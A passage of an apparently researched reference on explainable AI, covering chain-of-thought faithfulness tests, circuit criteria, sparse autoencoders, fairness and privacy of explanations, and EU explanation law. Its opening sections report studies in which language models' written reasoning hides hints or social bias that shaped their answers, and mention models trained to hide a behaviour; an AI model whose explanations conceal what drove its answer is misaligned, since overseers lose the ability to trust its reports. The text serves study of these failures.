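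Even a well-measured high rate shows only that the text usually mentions this kind of hint. The rest of the reasoning could still be invented. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a low rate may reflect incomplete explanations rather than unfaithful ones, because any short text has to leave things out. Barez and colleagues, by contrast, count completeness as part of faithfulness and require an explanation to include every causally important factor.

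Zaman and Srivastava supported their view by sampling many explanations for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one small model, though it stayed below 50% for two others. With hints hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra samples hardly raised the chance for the small models. Even the 90% figure is compatible with a low rate per explanation. If each explanation had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time, but someone who read only one would usually not learn about the hint. The language model that judged whether these texts mentioned the hint was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the texts it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of those that did.

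The disagreement is partly about what a word means. Requirement writers can avoid it by requiring separately that the stated reasons influenced the answer and that the text leaves out no major influence. The hint test mainly concerns the second requirement.

The test also requires a model whose answers change in response to hints. As models improve, fewer answers switch, and the remaining cases become less representative. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) uses a second language model to make realistic changes to the concepts in a question, then compares the concepts that affected the answer with those the explanation implies were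 important. On a task about social bias, this method revealed explanations that concealed the bias.

### Editing the reasoning

If the reasoning produced the answer, changing the reasoning should often change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this in four ways on a 175-billion-parameter model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the reasoning short, had another model paraphrase it, replaced it with rows of dots, and inserted a mistake and let the original model continue from there.

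In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures and got the correct answer, 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% partway through its reasoning. The model continued from the altered figure and calculated 6%, which was not among the options, then chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%. In this case, the answer depended on the written steps.

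The model's answers with full reasoning differed from its answers without reasoning more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come merely from having more text to process. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference, so its exact wording was probably not important. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on written steps when it can already answer without them. These models are now old, and the figures do not describe current ones, but the explanation is a reason to run the test on hard questions as well as easy ones.

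An unchanged answer does not prove that the reasoning was false. Barez and colleagues note that networks often have several routes to the same result, and that another can take over when one fails. A model might therefore use the steps it wrote and still reach the same answer without them. A changed answer is also ambiguous because the model may be reacting to text unlike anything it would write, just as it may react to unnatural inputs in deletion tests.

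A changed answer also leaves open what shaped the reasoning in the first place. Zaman and Srivastava measured this by combining hints and reasoning from different runs. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with a hint, $c$ and $c_h$ the reasoning the model writes for each, and $p_h$ the probability it gives to the hinted answer. Then, averaging over questions,

$$\text{direct effect}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)\bigr],\qquad \text{indirect effect}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\bigr].$$

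In a hypothetical example, the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% without the hint or the reasoning that the hint prompted. Adding only the hint raises the probability to 25%, a direct effect of 15 percentage points. Adding only the reasoning raises it from 10% to 40%, an indirect effect of 30 points.

With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a positive indirect effect in all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer, but readers would not have known that the professor's opinion had shaped the reasoning. Such reasoning can pass the editing test and fail the hint test, and both results would be correct.

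### Predicting answers to altered questions

The simulation tests that researchers run with people also work with language models as the readers, which makes them cheap enough to repeat thousands of times. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives a predictor model a question, the tested model's answer and a slightly altered question. The predictor guesses the tested model's answer to the altered question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

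$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% gains 6 of the 20 available percentage points, so it scores 30%. The altered questions used real cases from tables of data, such as patients who differed from the original patient in at most two recorded features. Scores ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models, and from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes across subjects.

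Some explanations were seriously misleading, which the averages don't show. In roughly 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

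Any sensible account of the answer might also score well. The researchers checked this by substituting explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Models with no access to the one being explained could therefore provide most of the benefit. This weakens the case for treating the score as a measure of faithfulness, although a reader who only wants to predict the model may not mind which model wrote the explanation.

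The small advantage may come from models' special knowledge of themselves, but Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no evidence of this in a related test. They trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change behaviour, and each learned to predict the other's behaviour just as accurately as its own. The two studies do not strictly conflict, since one tested written explanations and the other tested yes/no predictions after training for the task.

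Karvonen and colleagues took their cases from real conversations. In one, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. Training models to predict such effects helped them predict effects for new kinds of prompt. Training them to write open-ended explanations had mixed results. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

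Like a fidelity score, the prediction test does not establish what the model computes internally, and its result depends on which inputs the researchers choose. Written reasoning can be useful for monitoring a model even when it is inadequate as an explanation.

### What a circuit has to satisfy

Researchers who want to explain the computation itself often look for a circuit, a small set of a network's components that they say performs a particular task. The components may be attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues proposed three requirements for circuits. Let $M$ be the set of all model components, $C$ the circuit, and $F(S)$ the model's score on the task when only the components in $S$ are working normally.

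- Faithfulness requires the circuit alone to perform like the whole model, so $|F(M)-F(C)|$ should be small.
- Completeness requires the two to stay alike when they suffer the same damage. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit, $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ should be small.
- Minimality requires every component to have a use. For each component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other circuit components for which $|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$ is large.

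Here faithfulness has a narrower meaning than elsewhere, because it only compares scores. It is closer to what this reference calls fidelity.

Take a constructed network with four components, $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$, each worth 1 when it works and 0 when someone removes it. The score is

$$F=4p+2\max(q,r),$$

so $q$ and $r$ can each do the same job, and $s$ does nothing. The whole network scores 6.

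| Proposed circuit | Score | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 4 | No | No | Yes |
| $p,q$ | 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| $p,r$ | 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| $p,q,r$ | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $p,q,r,s$ | 6 | Yes | Yes | No |

The circuit of $p$ and $q$ matches the whole network perfectly, but removing $q$ from both lowers the circuit's score to 4, while the network still scores 6 because $r$ takes over. An engineer who trusted the faithfulness score would wrongly expect removing $q$ to disable the behaviour. In the circuit of $p$, $q$ and $r$, removing $q$ alone also changes nothing, so the minimality test has to try removing it together with other components. With $r$ already removed, removing $q$ lowers the score from 6 to 4, so $q$ belongs in the circuit.

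Wang and colleagues applied the requirements to GPT-2 small, an early language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Their circuit used 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and achieved about 87% of the full model's score. When the researchers disabled some heads, they found that backup heads took over, much like $r$ in the example. The tests for completeness also exposed gaps in their account.

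A faithfulness score can hide errors if $F$ is an average over many inputs. A circuit that scores 9 on one sentence and 3 on another has the same average as a model that scores 6 on both. An evaluator should therefore also compare the circuit and the model sentence by sentence.

### How the score depends on removal, and whether other circuits fit

Removing a component from a network means replacing its output with zero, with its average output over many inputs, or with its output on a different input. In a second constructed network, the score is the sum of the outputs of two components, $u$ and $v$. On the sentence under test, $u$ outputs 4, although its average is 0, and $v$ outputs 2, as it does on every sentence. If the proposed circuit is $u$ alone, it reproduces 4 out of 6, or 67%, of the full score when the evaluator sets $v$ to zero, and all of it when the evaluator sets $v$ to its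 average of 2.

Both figures are correct. Setting $v$ to zero tests what produces the whole score, while setting it to its average tests what makes this sentence different from others. This is similar to choosing a baseline for a feature attribution. The choice also matters in real networks. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders reported in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that seemingly minor changes in how researchers remove components can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score. A claim that a circuit is "87% faithful" should therefore state the replacement, the inputs used to compute it, and the task score.

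Finding one good circuit does not rule out others. In the first constructed network, $p,q$ and $p,r$ are equally faithful and equally small. Both fail the completeness test, but that test may not always resolve the ambiguity, and testing every set $K$ soon becomes impractical because a circuit of 26 heads has more than 67 million subsets. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) found that, in small networks that computed simple logical functions, many circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Larger networks may be less ambiguous, but researchers cannot assume so without looking for alternatives. Lee and colleagues regard this ambiguity as a reason why interventions on internal features often fail to fix a model. Several features may seem to control a behaviour, with no principled way to tell which one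 does.

### Whether internal features are reproducible

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers describe a network in terms of features found by a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the model's internal activity from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. Someone then labels each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

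The autoencoder starts from random numbers, so one check is to train it twice on the same activity from the same model and count the features that appear in both runs. Paulo and Belrose did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). When they trained an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs.

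The other 70% may still be valid. One run might find a single feature for days of the week while another finds a separate feature for each day, and both could describe the activity accurately. But the features from one run are not a complete list of the concepts the model uses, so a missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Anyone who bases a claim on a particular feature should check that it reappears under other random seeds.

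The training data also matters. Lee and colleagues describe a feature for refusing requests that researchers found in chat-style text, but that did not carry over when they gave the same model ordinary web text. Testing new seeds on the same chat data would not have revealed this, so a reproducibility test also needs to use different data.

A reproducible feature can still fail to explain the behaviour in question. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by giving a capable language model a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, then asking how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. The model predicted no better with access to sparse autoencoder features than with the transcript alone. Two other tools that describe a model's internal activity, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders, did not help either. Their outputs usually included both the concept that the edit changed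 and the behaviour, but almost never included a claim that one caused the other.

The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to hide an unusual behaviour and the tools revealed out-of-place concepts. In ordinary conversations the cause was already visible in the prompt, and the difficulty was working out which part mattered. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor alter the prompt or the model's internal activity, because that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result therefore provides little evidence about methods that intervene on components, such as circuit tests. When behaviour depends on a prompt's wording, changing the wording and rerunning the model is still the more reliable way to find the cause.

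## Fairness, privacy and transferability as requirements on the model

An explanation method describes a finished model without changing it. If a lender switches to a more faithful method, its model will still approve the same applicants, hold the same traces of its training data and make the same mistakes when the lender expands into another country. These are matters of fairness, privacy and transferability, which Li and colleagues therefore treat as constraints on the model. An explanation can help someone notice that a model violates one of these constraints, but fixing the problem requires changing the model or how the organization uses it.

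### Two measures of group fairness

Researchers have many formal definitions of fairness between groups. Two common ones compare approval rates. Let $\hat Y=1$ mean that the model approves an applicant, $Y=1$ that the applicant would repay, and $G$ the applicant's group:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{DP}}=P(\hat Y=1\mid G=1)-P(\hat Y=1\mid G=2),$$

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{EO}}=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,\,G=1)-P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,\,G=2).$$

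A model satisfies demographic parity if it approves the same share of each group ($\Delta_{\mathrm{DP}} = 0$). It satisfies equality of opportunity if, among people who would repay, it approves the same share of each group ($\Delta_{\mathrm{EO}} = 0$).

Neither formula refers to an explanation. An analyst needs only the decisions and each applicant's group to calculate the first. The second also requires knowing who would have repaid, which a lender can only estimate for the people it refused.

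### A zero attribution and a 40-point gap

In a constructed example, a lender's model approves everyone who lives in certain postcodes and refuses everyone else. The model receives the applicant's group, a protected attribute such as ethnicity, as an input but ignores it. In group 1, 80% of applicants live in approved postcodes, compared with 40% in group 2.

Changing only an applicant's group never changes the model's decision, so the gradient, single deletions and the interventional Shapley value all correctly give the group attribute a score of zero. But the two groups' approval rates are 80% and 40%, so the model misses demographic parity by 40 percentage points. Removing the attribute from the inputs would not change any decision.

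The explanations also cannot show whether the model satisfies equality of opportunity. Here are two possibilities, with 100 applicants in each group:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 80 | 40 | 40 points |
| First case: would repay | 60 | 30 | |
| First case: approved among those who would repay | 60 (100%) | 30 (100%) | 0 points |
| Second case: would repay | 60 | 60 | |
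| Second case: approved among those who would repay | 54 (90%) | 30 (50%) | 40 points |

The model and the applicants' inputs are the same in both cases, so every explanation is the same too. Only information about repayment distinguishes the two cases.

Conditional Shapley values, which average over applicants who match on the known features, might lead an auditor to look for a proxy for group. With groups of equal size, the overall approval rate is 60%. Learning someone's group first moves the expected rate to 80% or 40%, while learning it after the postcode changes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives everyone in group 1 a score of 0.1 for their group and everyone in group 2 a score of −0.1. But the difference between these scores is only half the gap in approval rates.

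A non-zero attribution does not prove that a model violates demographic parity either. Suppose the lender approves group 2 applicants from additional postcodes until 80% of group 2 applicants get loans. The attribute now affects decisions and has a non-zero score, but the approval rates are equal. Discrimination law might forbid this remedy, and some people would consider it unfair to individuals in group 1. They would be applying a different definition of fairness, which explanations are better suited to checking.

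### What explanations contribute as evidence

Researchers often claim more for explanations than this. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, reviewed 175 articles and sorted their claims into seven types:

- Explanations help achieve fairness, with no definition of fairness given.
- They let people report on formal fairness, such as the two measures above.
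- They let people find the sources of formal unfairness.
- They let people reduce it.
- They inform people's own judgements of whether a system is fair.
- They make people perceive a system as fairer.
- They let people put their own ideas of fairness into practice.

Deck and colleagues found that many claims were vague, lacked an ethical basis for the chosen definition of fairness, or overstated what explanation methods can do. Some papers, for example, treated a low score for a protected attribute as a guarantee of demographic parity. Deck and colleagues reject this because, as the postcode example shows, a low score is neither necessary nor sufficient for group fairness.

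Some developers run LIME and, if the model relies on a protected attribute, drop that attribute and retrain. Others penalize the model during training when the attribute has a high SHAP score. Both of these popular remedies change the model, but it can still use a proxy for the attribute. They can also make the model less fair. For example, some students can afford coaching and a second attempt at a college admission test, so the same test score may predict different results for different groups. A model that has to ignore group membership may apply the majority's pattern to everyone.

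Explanations are more useful for questions about how a model reaches its decisions. An attribution can show that the lender's model relies entirely on postcode, which approval rates cannot show, and an analyst can then count how many people from each group live in each postcode. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) describes a similar case in which researchers applied LIME to models that predicted whether young offenders would reoffend. They found that the models relied largely on static variables, which a person cannot change. This finding is a good reason to investigate further, but it does not measure how differently the models treat any two groups.

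A fair decision process involves more than the model's inputs. Deck and colleagues cite six components of such a process from research on organizations, including the suppression of bias and the chance to correct a decision. Explanations may help suppress bias, but correcting decisions requires an appeals process.

Later surveys disagree about how much explanations can do for fairness. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still lists fairness as a benefit and states that uncovering bias can "ensure" fair decisions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that a large class of methods, those that only query a finished model, cannot reliably certify that the model is fair. The second position is better supported, because such methods can miss proxies and people can produce explanations that hide a model's bias. An auditor should calculate fairness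 measures from the model's decisions and use explanations to look for the causes of any bias.

### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

Fairness is also a requirement on explanation methods, because a method may describe the model more accurately for some groups than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this on four datasets in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each dataset, then explained both models with LIME, SHAP and two surrogates for the whole model. One surrogate was a small decision tree and the other was a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. They measured fidelity as the share of predictions on which the explanation matched the model.

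The table shows the average difference in fidelity between groups for the neural networks, in percentage points.

| Prediction | Groups | LIME | GAM | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 20.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 12.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | Race | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

An overall average can hide such differences. On the bar exam data, LIME's fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below its overall average. The worst-served group can also be the majority. On the income data, fidelity for the worse-served sex was 20.6 points below that for the other sex but only 6.9 points below the average, so the worse-served sex must have made up about two-thirds of the people.

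SHAP had no gap between groups when it used all the model's features. This doesn't rule out unfair explanations, because SHAP scores must add up to the model's output for everyone, even if the individual scores mislead some groups more than others. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to keep explanations short.

These gaps can distort a fairness audit. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, for a surrogate $g$ of a model $f$,

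$$\Delta_{\mathrm{DP}}(g)-\Delta_{\mathrm{DP}}(f)=\bar r_1-\bar r_2,$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_2$ are the average values of $g(x)-f(x)$ in the two groups. Suppose a surrogate for the postcode model approves 75% of group 1 and 55% of group 2. Its average errors are −5 and +15 percentage points, so it shows a 20-point gap in approval rates when the real gap is 40. The errors keep their signs in this formula and can cancel out, so equal average errors do not mean that the surrogate is accurate for either group.

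Balagopalan and colleagues report that *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) also found differences between groups, using other measures of quality. The size of the difference depends heavily on the data and the method, ranging from 0.6 to 20.6 points in the table above, so a supplier would have to test for it on the buyer's own model and data.

A gap in explanation quality may come from the explanation method or the model. *Fairness and Explainability* uses such gaps to measure bias in the model's decision procedure. But the income network had a gap of 20.6 points with LIME and 2.4 with the GAM, so one method's gap is weak evidence about the model. Balagopalan and colleagues reduced LIME's gaps on three of the four datasets by giving more weight to the examples it had got wrong, without changing the networks. They also retrained the bar exam network to make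 its decisions fairer, which cut the decision tree's gap from 7.4 points to 0.8. An auditor who is not allowed to change the model would have to try reweighting the examples.

It is less clear how much these gaps harm people. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations. As the fidelity gap grew from 0 to 15 points, the difference between the officer's accuracy for men and for women also grew. They estimated that more than 200 of the roughly 60,000 people who apply to American law schools each year would get a wrong decision as a result. No real officers took part, and the assumptions about how people respond to explanations came from experiments on a different task.

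### Explanations that reveal training data

Privacy is a requirement on the model because a model can memorize records it was trained on. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the data came from a hospital, a successful attack could reveal that a person was a patient there.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Explaining Machine Learning Models*, tested whether explanations make it easier for an attacker to tell if a record was used to train a model. Training tends to move a model's decision boundary away from the training records, so the output changes little around them and their gradients are small. An attacker can therefore guess that a record was used if its gradient scores vary little. Half the records in each test were from the training data, so random guessing would be right half the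 time.

The attack beat guessing on shopping records and on hospital records from Texas. The models had overfitted both, with accuracy falling from 100% on training data to 75% on new data for the shopping records, and from 98% to 52% for the hospital records. The attack failed on census records and diabetes records, where accuracy was almost the same on training data and new data. The models had also overfitted two sets of photographs, but the attack failed on them because gradients varied too much from one picture to the next.

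An evaluator can run the attack with and without explanations to decide whether the leak comes from the model or the explanation method. When Shokri and colleagues let the attacker see how large the model's error was on each record, adding the explanation gave no further advantage. The model itself leaks in that case, and withholding explanations would not protect anyone. If an attack works only with explanations, the lender can change the method or restrict who sees the explanations.

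Some methods reveal training records by design. One kind explains a prediction by showing the training records that affected it most. A training record often has a large effect on its own prediction, so an attacker can test whether a record was in the training data by submitting it and checking whether the explanation includes it. The table shows how often this worked when the explanation contained five records.

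| Data | Group | Share of the data | Records revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes patients | Everyone | 100% | 63% |
| | Children up to 10 | 0.2% | 100% |
| Census | Everyone | 100% | 21% |
| | Asian and Pacific Islander | 3% | 40% |
| | Black | 10% | 16% |
| Pictures of dogs and fish | All pictures | 100% | 24% |
| | Pictures with birds | 0.6% | 84% |

Unusual records were often at greater risk, probably because models tend to memorize them. The pattern has exceptions, such as the Black people in the census data, and some groups were tiny. Children made up 0.2% of the patients, or about four of the 2,000 records in each training set. A more elaborate attack, which needed no records to start with, recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 training pictures but less than 5% of the census and patient records.

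Attacks on LIME and SmoothGrad did no better than guessing. However, Shokri and colleagues ran these tests on smaller training sets, where the gradient attack also failed on the shopping records. They also suggest that this apparent safety may be a flaw. If a model has memorized a person's record, a faithful explanation of its prediction for that person should reflect the memorization. A requirement for faithfulness can therefore conflict with one for privacy. For example, an explanation made of random numbers would meet the privacy requirement but would not be faithful.

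Researchers have since found other leaks. *SoK* (2026), a review of these attacks, reports that a surrogate for the whole model can be more vulnerable to membership inference than the model it imitates. *DeepLeak* (2026) describes attacks that infer a person's private inputs from the Shapley values that explain their prediction. In a linear model, for example, the interventional Shapley value of an input is its weight times its difference from the average. If the weight is 0.5 per £1,000 of income, the average income is £30,000 and the Shapley value is 5, the person earns £40,000. This matters when someone else sees the explanation. *DeepLeak* also proposes changes to explanation methods that reduce membership leakage while keeping the explanations useful.

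A supplier who reports only an attack's average accuracy may understate the privacy risk. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 training records and 1,000 others, an attack identifies 20 training records with certainty and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is 50.5%, barely better than chance, but 20 people have lost their privacy. *SoK* therefore emphasizes the share of training records that an attack identifies at a fixed rate of false alarms. A privacy requirement should specify that rate and what the attacker can see.

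### The pneumonia model and its use

A model is transferable if what it learned still holds in a new setting. The best-known failure involves models for predicting which pneumonia patients were at high risk of dying. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk, the plan was to treat low-risk patients as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that assigned a lower risk to patients with a history of asthma.

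The rule was true of the data. Caruana (2017) explains that doctors considered pneumonia patients with asthma to be at very high risk, so they often admitted them to intensive care and treated them aggressively. These patients also tended to seek help sooner. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Sending them home would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

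Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive treatment and 20% would die at home, while 10% of other patients die. A model trained on hospital records correctly predicts a 5% death rate for asthma patients. It would do well on held-out records because those patients received the same treatment. But a hospital that used it to send 1,000 asthma patients home would expect 50 deaths but see 200.

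The rule was a faithful explanation because it was part of the model, and a better explanation method would have produced the same rule. Readers needed medical knowledge to see that the rule made the model dangerous for this purpose. The prediction might be right for another purpose. Caruana (2022) describes a later model of pneumonia risk as correct for insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under normal care, but needing repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. A transferability requirement should therefore name the decision that the model will guide.

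Retraining on the same records would not have solved the problem, and collecting the right data would have meant withholding treatment from people with asthma, which Caruana considers unethical. The researchers could have edited the rule by hand or kept asthma patients out of the scheme, but neither would have fully fixed the neural network, the most accurate model. It had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could read it to check what else it had learned. The researchers judged it too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. Their caution looks justified, because the later, readable model also gave a lower risk to patients with heart disease, a history of chest pain or an obstructed airway.

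## Transparency and accountability as requirements on the whole system

Being able to read the asthma rule would have protected patients only if someone had the authority to stop the system from being used on them. A requirement for transparency or accountability usually covers both the readable model and the people who act on it, so whoever writes one has to specify what the model, the explanation method and the organization must each do.

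### What can be transparent

Lipton describes three ways a model can be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from an input and the model's parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The third, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, for instance whether someone can prove that training will arrive at a single solution.

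Simulatability depends on how much of the model a person needs to follow. A decision tree that asks ten yes/no questions on every path can contain 1,023 questions. An applicant checking her own refusal has to follow only ten, while an auditor may have to read the whole tree.

Decomposability requires inputs that people understand. Even then, a weight that looks easy to interpret can mislead, because its meaning depends on the model's other inputs. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

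The hypothetical lender's formula, $f = 4a + 2bc$, is simulatable because anyone can calculate the score, and decomposable because its inputs (a steady income, savings and a long address history) are ordinary facts about a person. It lacks algorithmic transparency, however, because training on the lender's files could just as well have produced $4a + 2b$ or $4a + 2c$. If an applicant asks why she should lose two points for moving house, the lender cannot tell from its data whether she should.

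An explanation method is transparent if readers can find out how it produced the explanation. A score of 1 for savings means little to someone who doesn't know that it is a Shapley value with "no" as the baseline, since deleting savings alone would give the same applicant a score of 2. A method's transparency is independent of the model's transparency. LIME's procedure is public even when the network it explains is unreadable, and a supplier could explain a readable model with secret software.

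An organization's transparency concerns what it tells people about its decisions. Suppose the lender publishes its formula but lets loan officers overrule the score without giving a reason. Anyone can calculate the scores, but two applicants with 6 points may get different decisions, and neither can find out why.

### What accountability needs besides explanations

*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* defines accountability as providing evidence, such as data, permissions and logs, that shows who is responsible for an outcome and under which rules. A lender could meet this definition by keeping perfect records of a wrong decision, even if it never reversed the decision. Accountability in the fuller sense means that someone must answer for a decision and can correct it.

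In a constructed case, an applicant has all three inputs, but a clerk records her as having no steady income. The model gives her 2 points instead of 6, and the lender refuses her. The notice says that she lacks a steady income, which is a faithful explanation of the model's output. She replies with her payslips. To put this right, the lender needs three things that no explanation method can supply:

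- **Records.** Someone has to be able to retrieve the inputs, the version of the model and the score. Without them, nobody can tell whether the mistake was in her file or in the formula.
- **Authority.** The person who reads the payslips must have the power to reverse the refusal. An officer who agrees with the applicant but cannot change the decision is no help to her.
- **A route of appeal.** She has to know where to send the payslips and when to expect an answer, and the lender should check whether the clerk made the same mistake with other applicants.

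The explanation still matters, because without it she would not have known to send payslips. Lipton sets two conditions for an explanation that people can contest. It must make claims that someone could show to be false, and there must be a way to challenge those claims and change the decision if they prove false. "You have no steady income" meets the first condition, but "your profile did not meet our criteria" does not. Only the lender's procedures can meet the second condition.

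*XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) similarly leaves a process for objections out of its criteria for choosing an explanation method, because having such a process relates more to the system as a whole.

### What EU law requires, and of whom

In the leading European case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract for €10 a month after the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that anything more was a trade secret. It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

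An Austrian court ruled against the firm in October 2019, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the firm had already done enough. The dispute eventually reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which decided it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The Court held that:

- The firm must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data.
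- The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula would not meet this condition, and neither would a detailed description of every step.
- The complexity of the system does not excuse anyone from explaining it.
- It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.
- If a firm believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A country cannot exclude trade secrets in advance.

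The first of these points amounts to a requirement for faithfulness and the second to one for comprehensibility, and a firm has to meet both. The Court based them on the explanation's purpose, which is to help people use their GDPR right to contest certain fully automated decisions and to have a human intervene. They cannot use that right properly without knowing the reasons for the decision.

Checking whether the explanation is true is harder. To let CK verify it, the Austrian court's expert wanted her to receive the formula, the value the firm gave her on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not require all of this. A person in CK's position may therefore get a readable explanation that she cannot test, and testing it would fall to an authority, a court or an auditor with access to the model.

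The Court's suggestion about different data needs the same care as a deletion test, because changing one item at a time can miss items that affect the result only in combination. At the constructed lender, an applicant with only a steady income scores 4 and needs 5. Adding either savings or a long address history would not help her, but adding both would raise her score to 6.

The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for high-risk systems, including those that decide who can get essential services such as loans. The table compares these duties with the duty in CK's case.

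| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | What they must provide | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever controls the data processing | The person concerned | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | Now |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider, which develops the system | The deployer, which uses it | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions covering its accuracy, limits and logs | From 2 December 2027 for lending |
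| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The person affected | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | Formally from 2 August 2026, but its present effect is uncertain |

The instructions required by *Article 13*, as the European Commission publishes it, are for the lender, so the article gives rejected applicants nothing directly. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". Krutský and colleagues note that experts dispute whether the AI Act legally requires explanation methods at all. A provider whose model is as simple as the lender's formula might meet the duty without an explanation method.

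*Article 86*, also published by the European Commission, covers the decision as well as the model. If a loan officer decides after seeing a score, the applicant is entitled to know what part the score played. Shapley values describe how the model reached the score but not what the officer did with it, so the lender has to record the officer's reasons.

### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the requirements for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include lending, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the requirements for AI in certain regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 13 is among the postponed provisions. The regulation does not amend the GDPR, so the duty in CK's case is unaffected.

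Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. The Act's general start date also remained 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms. The copy of *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which adds dates to the text, therefore gives that date as the day the right took effect.

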